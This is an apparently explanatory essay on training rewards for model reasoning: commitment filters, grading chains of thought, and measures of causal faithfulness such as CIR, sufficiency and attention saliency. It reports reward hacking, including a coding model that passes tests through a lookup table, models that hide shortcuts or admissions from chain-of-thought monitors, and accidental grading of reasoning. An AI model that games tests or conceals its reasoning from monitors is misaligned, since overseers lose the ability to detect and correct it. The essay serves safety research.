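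Before training, a developer could run the probe on a set of justified caveats and refusals to see how many it would flag. After training, the developer could measure refusal rates and how well the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, to check whether the model had stopped giving caveats or refusals it should give. The simplest safeguard is to apply the filter only to prompts that have a checkable answer and raise no safety question, and to use the ordinary reward for the rest.

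### Whether training should touch the reasoning at all

Most of these failures are possible only because the reward depends on the reasoning text, so some developers would rather keep that text out of the reward. In late September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines on what a developer should document before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that one guideline is to prevent automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. ProFIL's probe is an automated grader of this reasoning.

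The rule protects the chain of thought as a source of evidence about what an agent is doing. OpenAI researchers found in *CoT Monitoring* that a language model reading an agent's chain of thought detected reward hacking much better than a monitor that saw only the agent's actions and outputs. If training lowers the reward for chains of thought that reveal reward hacking, the agent may keep hacking but stop writing about it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes a wider worry, at OpenAI and elsewhere, that this kind of monitoring could be fragile to changes in training.

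Even weak pressure on a model's reasoning might matter. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* considers a model that mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the rollouts a grader sees. If the grader penalizes only those rollouts, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goals, while the rest of its reasoning, and any overall monitorability score, stayed the same. Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that accidental grading had made the OpenAI models under review suppress such concerning statements. ProFIL applies much more pressure per rollout than a grader that barely reacts to the reasoning, because a flag removes the whole reward.

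ProFIL is less worrying than a reward that punishes bad intentions, because it isn't designed to detect them. But it also can't distinguish an admission from a recap. Suppose a coding model writes a program that passes the tests by recognising their inputs, then adds, "This won't work on anything else." The program already counts as correct, so the admission is post-commitment text. A filter that discouraged such text would remove the admission, which is what an overseer most needs to read.

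A complete ban on rewards that depend on reasoning text is also easier to enforce than a ban with exceptions. An automated scan can look for any such reward, but if some are allowed, somebody has to decide which ones are accidents. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function by mistake, and the error went unnoticed long enough to affect two other models.

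The case for exceptions to a ban on grading a model's reasoning starts from the fact that a ban alone won't keep the reasoning informative. Redwood Research warns against focusing too much on this kind of training, because rewards on outputs can also change the reasoning, and new models learn from text that earlier models wrote. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought, and that stronger pretraining improves its ability to reason without one. The researchers call these measures imperfect proxies, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. These findings don't show that grading the reasoning is harmless.

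A filter that removed only surplus text would make the reasoning easier to monitor. Such a filter is easiest to defend for small models on maths problems, where the answer key is reliable and there is little misconduct for the reasoning to reveal. It is much harder to defend for agents that use tools, because the text after a successful action may explain how the agent achieved it. For those agents, a probe that stops generation when the model is in use can save tokens without putting training pressure on the reasoning, although it could also cut off text that reveals misconduct.

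If a developer makes an exception, it should at least measure monitorability before and after training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and OpenAI has released datasets and code that others can use to do the same. An overall score could miss the rare admissions in Redwood's scenario, so tests for a filter like ProFIL should include cases where the model has something to admit after reaching the answer.

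## Rewarding steps that the answer depends on

A commitment filter doesn't test whether the steps before the commitment point contributed to the answer, so an immediate guess passes easily. Several recent training methods try to address this by rewarding either reasoning that the answer depends on or steps that prove sound when checked.

Two invented chains make the methods easier to compare. The question is "What is 17 × 24 − 19?", with four options, and the correct answer is 389.

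- The guess is a single step of five tokens: "It's probably 389."
- The derivation has six steps of ten tokens each. The first three work out that 17 × 24 = 408 and 408 − 19 = 389, and the number 389 is the last token of step 3. The other three steps restate the result.

Suppose the forced answer is 389 with probability 0.25 until the chain states that number, and with probability 0.95 afterwards. The guess then has a post-commitment ratio of 0, and the derivation has a ratio of 3/5 = 0.6. At a threshold of 0.5, ProFIL would favour the guess, as in the earlier four-option example.

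### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, define two measures. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) is a graded form of forced answering. Let p_k be the probability of the model's own final answer after the first k tokens of the chain, and p_T the probability after all T tokens. Then

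CIR = (1/T) Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. With base-2 logarithms, it runs from 0, when the probabilities are equal, to 1, when one is 0 and the other is 1. A chain has a low CIR if the model would have given the same answer without most of it.

In the example, JS(0.25, 0.95) is 0.42. Four of the guess's five tokens come before the number, so its CIR is 4/5 × 0.42 = 0.34. The derivation's CIR is 29/60 × 0.42 = 0.20, and it would be 0.41 if the chain had stopped after step 3. CIR already penalises restatement, because tokens after the answer increase T and add almost nothing to the sum. But it doesn't detect the guess, because the model picked 389 while writing the chain and then copied it, so the answer does depend on the text. CIR would detect the guess only if the model had written nothing, or had already favoured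 389 before it started writing.

The other measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether the chain contains enough to reach the answer. A program deletes the answer from the chain wherever it appears. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then tries to work out the answer twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two results agree and 0 otherwise.

The derivation gets an SR of 1, because "408 − 19 =" is enough to recover 389 without the question. The guess is reduced to "It's probably", which is useless without the question, so its SR should be 0. However, the formula as stated would give 1 if GPT-4o-mini replied "no answer found" both times, so an implementation should also require the agreed answer to match the model's own. The restatement doesn't affect SR.

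### What ordinary training does to both measures

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and algorithmic exercises with automatic checks. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, so the model had mostly settled on its answer before it wrote its chain of thought.

They then trained the model again to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason was about 5 points less accurate on average than the one trained to answer directly. On tasks where either measure had ended higher, it was 18 points more accurate. The chain seems to be neglected in training mainly on tasks where the model doesn't need it. In an extreme case, Llama-3.2-3B solved grid puzzles with a chain consisting only of the words "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the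 prompt.

Results were better on the hardest level of the MATH problems, where CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42, and accuracy from 11% to 56%. The declines may also not carry over to the distilled DeepSeek models in Parekh's experiments, because those models had learned to write long chains and the starting models here had not.

### Two remedies

One remedy is to fine-tune the model on good reasoning before reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues did this on eight tasks where both CIR and SR had ended near zero, using chains from OpenAI's o3-mini with the final answers removed. With 64 examples, CIR ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. With enough examples, accuracy also rose, from about 0.3 to between 0.5 and 0.63.

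The other remedy adds one of the measures to the reward:

R = outcome + α × SR, or R = outcome + β × CIR

They got the best results with a weight of 1. To save computation, they estimated CIR from ten cuts instead of every token. Both measures rose, even when the reward included only one of them, and accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training. A model could raise SR just by copying the question into its chain, so they also tested a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained.

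But the bonus also goes to wrong answers. With α = 1, a wrong answer whose chain has an SR of 1 gets the same reward as a correct answer whose chain has an SR of 0. In a group with only wrong answers, any difference in the bonus produces the phantom advantages described earlier. The bonus can also reward invented numbers, because an answer that depends on them can still have a high CIR. In one published example, the task was to find the fewest swaps that make a string of ones and zeros alternate. The model trained on CIR wrote out two long lists of numbers without deriving any of them, and concluded that the answer was 557.

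Two other proposals limit the bonus to correct answers. *CRoS* (2026) scores how strongly the answer depends on the chain by scrambling the chain, and gives incorrect responses nothing for it. *Why2Speak* (2026), which trains models to decide when to intervene, uses

r = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

where dep is 1 if finishing the reasoning changes the decision compared with cutting it short. A correct decision earns 1 or 1.3, and a wrong one always earns 0.

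### Finding the tokens that matter with an attention mask

A transformer computes its representation of each token from earlier tokens, weighted by attention. Höth, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *AtManRL*, add a learned mask H to the attention scores:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + H) V

Q, K and V are the model's queries, keys and values, and d is their dimension. The mask covers only the tokens of the chain. A value of 0 leaves a token's attention weight unchanged, and a negative value reduces it. Every entry starts at −0.4, and the program multiplies this by 10 before adding it to the attention score, so at first each chain token has about 2% of its usual weight before normalisation. The model's weights and the text stay fixed while 200 optimisation steps adjust the mask to restore the probability of the answer. The tokens whose entries move back towards 0 are the ones the answer depends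 on.

The saliency reward is meant to be the average amount of attention that the mask has to restore. The total reward adds this average to an outcome reward of 0 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The printed formula for the saliency reward divides each entry by its starting value, which gives 1 for a token that stays suppressed and 0 for one that recovers, the reverse of the description. The results fit the description, so the error is probably in the notation.

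Höth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and tested it on 1,000 problems each from GSM8K and MMLU:

| Test set | Reward | Tokens per chain | Numbers among tokens | Solved within four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Outcome only | 187 | 11.4% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | With saliency | 104 | 16.8% | 89.6% |
| MMLU | Outcome only | 240 | 2.4% | 78.5% |
| MMLU | With saliency | 130 | 2.9% | 78.6% |

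The chains lost nearly half their length, but the experiments did not include a plain length penalty for comparison, and an average over tokens already favours short chains. Counting a problem as solved if any of four attempts succeeds could also hide a drop in single-attempt accuracy. Höth and colleagues describe saliency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and leave testing whether faithfulness increased to future work. They also suspect the reward discourages self-corrections such as "Wait, let me rethink".

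In the example, the text is fixed, so the model can copy 389 from it when answering. In the guess, 389 is one token in five. In the derivation, it appears four times among 60 tokens, and one copy may be enough. The guess would therefore probably get the higher average, and the mask might restore a copy in the restatement while the steps that calculated 389 get no credit.

### Routing information through the reasoning

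Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, leave the reward alone and change the update. In their account, information in a faithful response flows from the prompt P to the chain C and from there to the answer A. A shortcut runs directly from prompt to answer. They set three conditions:

- Sufficiency: the chain leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so the entropy H(A | C) is low.
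- Completeness: given the chain, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, so I(P; A | C) is close to 0.
- Necessity: changing the chain changes the answer.

They measure sufficiency with a separate reference model. For the other two, they compute how sensitive the loss on the answer is to each token's embedding, then compare the prompt's share of that sensitivity with the chain's. These measures correctly ranked two models, which acknowledged hints in their reasoning 89.4% and 54.3% of the time. Results from only two models are weak evidence that the measures are valid, and another of their measures, based on removing the chain, ranked the same pair in the wrong order.

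The four interventions apply when GRPO updates the weights:

- The update mask stops answer tokens from attending to the prompt.
- The gradient mask lets them attend to it, but blocks the learning signal along that path.
- CoT Gradient lets only the positions in the chain contribute directly to the weight update.
- FACT distorts the model's representation of the prompt in the direction that hurts most, so that relying on the prompt becomes less useful.

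In one experiment, Gemma3-1B solved arithmetic problems whose prompts included a professor's guess that was right 75% of the time. With ordinary GRPO, the model learned to follow the guess but rarely mentioned it. All four interventions made the model mention the guess much more often, and CoT Gradient also made it noticeably more accurate when the guess was wrong.

In another experiment, Gemma3-4B had to repair code and could pass the visible tests by listing their expected outputs in a lookup table. Every version learned to do this, and their code passed hidden tests only about 32% of the time. After ordinary training or training with the gradient mask, the chain of thought almost never contained the lookup table. It appeared far more often with the other three methods. Jia and colleagues saw the same pattern in a 12-billion-parameter model.

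They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary maths problems and added wrong hints only at test time. Models trained with CoT Gradient and ordinary GRPO had similar accuracy without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often. With CoT Gradient, the hint appeared in about 90% of the chains that followed it, whereas that share fell during ordinary GRPO training. These methods make shortcuts visible more reliably than they prevent them. They also don't need a grader to read the chain, so they would be compatible with OpenAI's guideline against grading reasoning.

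The three conditions don't catch either fault in the example, because none of them depends on how 389 got into the chain. "It's probably 389" leaves little uncertainty about the answer, the prompt adds little once the chain has stated the number, and changing the number would change the answer.

### Checking the content of each step

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) checks steps against documents supplied with the question. A step counts as faithful if those documents support its claims or if the claims follow logically from them. This criterion does not measure whether the step influenced the answer. The test set contains 437 chains, selected because automatic judges had disagreed about them, and humans labeled every step. Of the chains with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer.

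For training, a small Qwen3 model labels each of the K steps s_k as 1 (faithful) or 0, and the process reward is the faithful share:

R = R_format + R_F1 + (1/K) Σ_k s_k

R_format is −1 if the response lacks steps or a final answer, and 0 otherwise. R_F1 measures the word overlap with the correct answer. Pham and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3 on logic questions and on questions that require combining facts from several passages:

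| Model | Reward | Logic F1 | Multi-passage F1 | Faithful steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Answer only | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 |
| 1.7B | With process reward | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6 |
| 4B | Answer only | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7 |
| 4B | With process reward | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7 |
| 8B | Answer only | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1 |
| 8B | With process reward | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1 |

All the scores improved, though faithfulness rose much less in the two larger models. The scores in the last column come from Qwen3.5-27B, which also helped label the reward model's training data, so it isn't a fully independent judge. A Gemma model gave similar results, but a Gemma model had also helped label that data.

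If the reward is the share of steps that are faithful, a model can raise it by adding restatements. A chain with one unfaithful step out of four scores 0.75, and adding four faithful restatements raises the score to 0.875. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* instead keeps the correct steps before the error and samples a new continuation from there, which gives the model an example of how the step should have gone.

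The derivation scores 1 under the GRACE reward, with or without the restatement. A judge that requires the working would give the guess 0, but a judge that applies the definition literally could give it 1, because 389 does follow from the question.

### Which measure catches which fault

| Measure | Guess | Derivation with restatement | Fault caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-commitment ratio (lower is better) | 0 | 0.6 | Restatement |
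| CIR | 0.34 | 0.20 | Restatement |
| SR | 0 | 1 | Guess |
| Attention saliency | Probably higher | Probably lower | Restatement |
| Information-flow conditions | Met | Met | Neither |
| Share of faithful steps | 0 or 1 | 1 | Guess, with a strict judge |

The two measures that reward dependence, CIR and attention saliency, rank these chains the same way as the commitment filter. Adding either one to the filter would discourage restatement more strongly but do little to discourage the guess. CIR would also help when the model had its answer before writing. If the model already gives 389 a probability of 0.9, the chain "It's 389" has a ratio of 0 and passes the filter, but its CIR is below 0.01.

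### Depending on text the model didn't need

Dependence rewards are also weakest in that last case. When a model can answer immediately, a short chain that doesn't change its answer earns no bonus, but the model can earn one by writing text that temporarily moves it away from the answer.

Suppose the model opens with "At first sight this looks like 399", works with that number for several steps, and ends with "No, it's 389." If the false start lowers the probability of 389 to 0.02 for four fifths of the chain, CIR is at least 0.8 × 0.79 = 0.63, the highest value in any of these examples. The chain would also pass the commitment filter, since the first correct forced answer comes at the very end. Both parts of a combined reward would therefore favour a show of deliberation, which Parekh set out to remove. A probe on a frozen copy might still detect this, as it might when a model delays its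 answer.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) proposes removing a random step from the chain, then rewarding the model if its answer changes and penalising it if the answer stays the same. This catches the restated derivation, because the answer is still 389 after any one step is removed. A related problem is that it also penalises a chain that reaches 389 by two independent methods, although a reader should trust that chain more. The safest way for the model to earn the reward is to write chains in which removing any one step changes the answer.

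### Would a combination close the gap?

For these chains, a filter would work better with a sufficiency reward than with a dependence reward. The filter handles the restatement. SR handles the guess and probably the false start too, because neither contains the working. Restricting the bonus to correct answers, as *Why2Speak* does, would give

r = correct × (1 + 0.3 × SR)

In a group of eight, two correct derivations that stop on time each get a reward of 1.3, two correct guesses each get 1, and four wrong answers get 0. If the filter flags none of them, the advantages are +1.24 for the derivations, +0.73 for the guesses and −0.98 for the wrong answers. Training still reinforces the correct guesses, but less than the derivations. Without the four wrong answers, the guesses would have an advantage of −1.

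A tidy derivation written to justify a remembered answer would still pass both checks, so they do not establish causal faithfulness. Rewarding a model when its answer depends on its written steps gives it an incentive to write false starts, so a test of dependence is more useful as a check on the finished model. Even then, the evidence is indirect. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that all existing faithfulness measures are behavioural proxies, and that none can directly verify whether a chain reflects the internal computation.

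None of these papers tests a dependence or sufficiency reward together with a commitment filter, and neither does Parekh. Jia and colleagues say their interventions could in principle be combined with changes to the reward, but they didn't try it. The two kinds of training might push chain length in opposite directions. In the chains of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Yu and colleagues found correlations with length of 0.7 for CIR and 0.59 for SR, whereas a filter tends to shorten chains. SR is also harder to run because it needs two calls to an outside model for every rollout. Yu and colleagues halved the number of rollouts per prompt to make this feasible, and couldn't repeat those runs with different random seeds.
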